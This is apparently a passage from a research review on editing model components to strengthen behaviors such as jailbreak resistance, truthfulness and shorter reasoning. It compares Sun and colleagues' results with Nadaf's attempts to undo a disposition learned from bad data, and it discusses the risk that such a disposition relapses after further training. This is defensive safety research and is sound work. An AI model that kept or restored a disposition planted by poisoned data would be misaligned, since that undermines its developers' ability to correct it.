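The parameters ρ and α control the overall size of the edit and how many components it affects. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.9 gets a strength of 0.8, one with g = −0.7 gets −0.4, and one with g = 0.3 is unchanged. The edit can therefore strengthen components that support a behavior and weaken those that oppose it, while leaving components that have little to do with it unchanged.

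Sun and colleagues compared their edits with three steering methods for making models resist jailbreaks, prefer true answers and reason more briefly. They tested each goal on two models. With performance on other tasks held equal, the edits beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. One steering method came close on safety in Mistral-7B but did much worse on the other two goals.

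The best edits for safety and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while the best edits for shorter reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers. The formula favors sparse edits, so the small number of heads alone is weak evidence that safety and truthfulness are localized. The contrast with reasoning length is more informative, because the same method produced a much wider edit for that behavior.

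These results are better than Nadaf's, but the problem was easier. Sun and colleagues strengthened useful behavior in ordinary models and did not try to undo a disposition learned from bad data. They also didn't test for relapse. Like Nadaf's edits, theirs change only what components write, so later layers could still respond to the old signal if further training brought it back.
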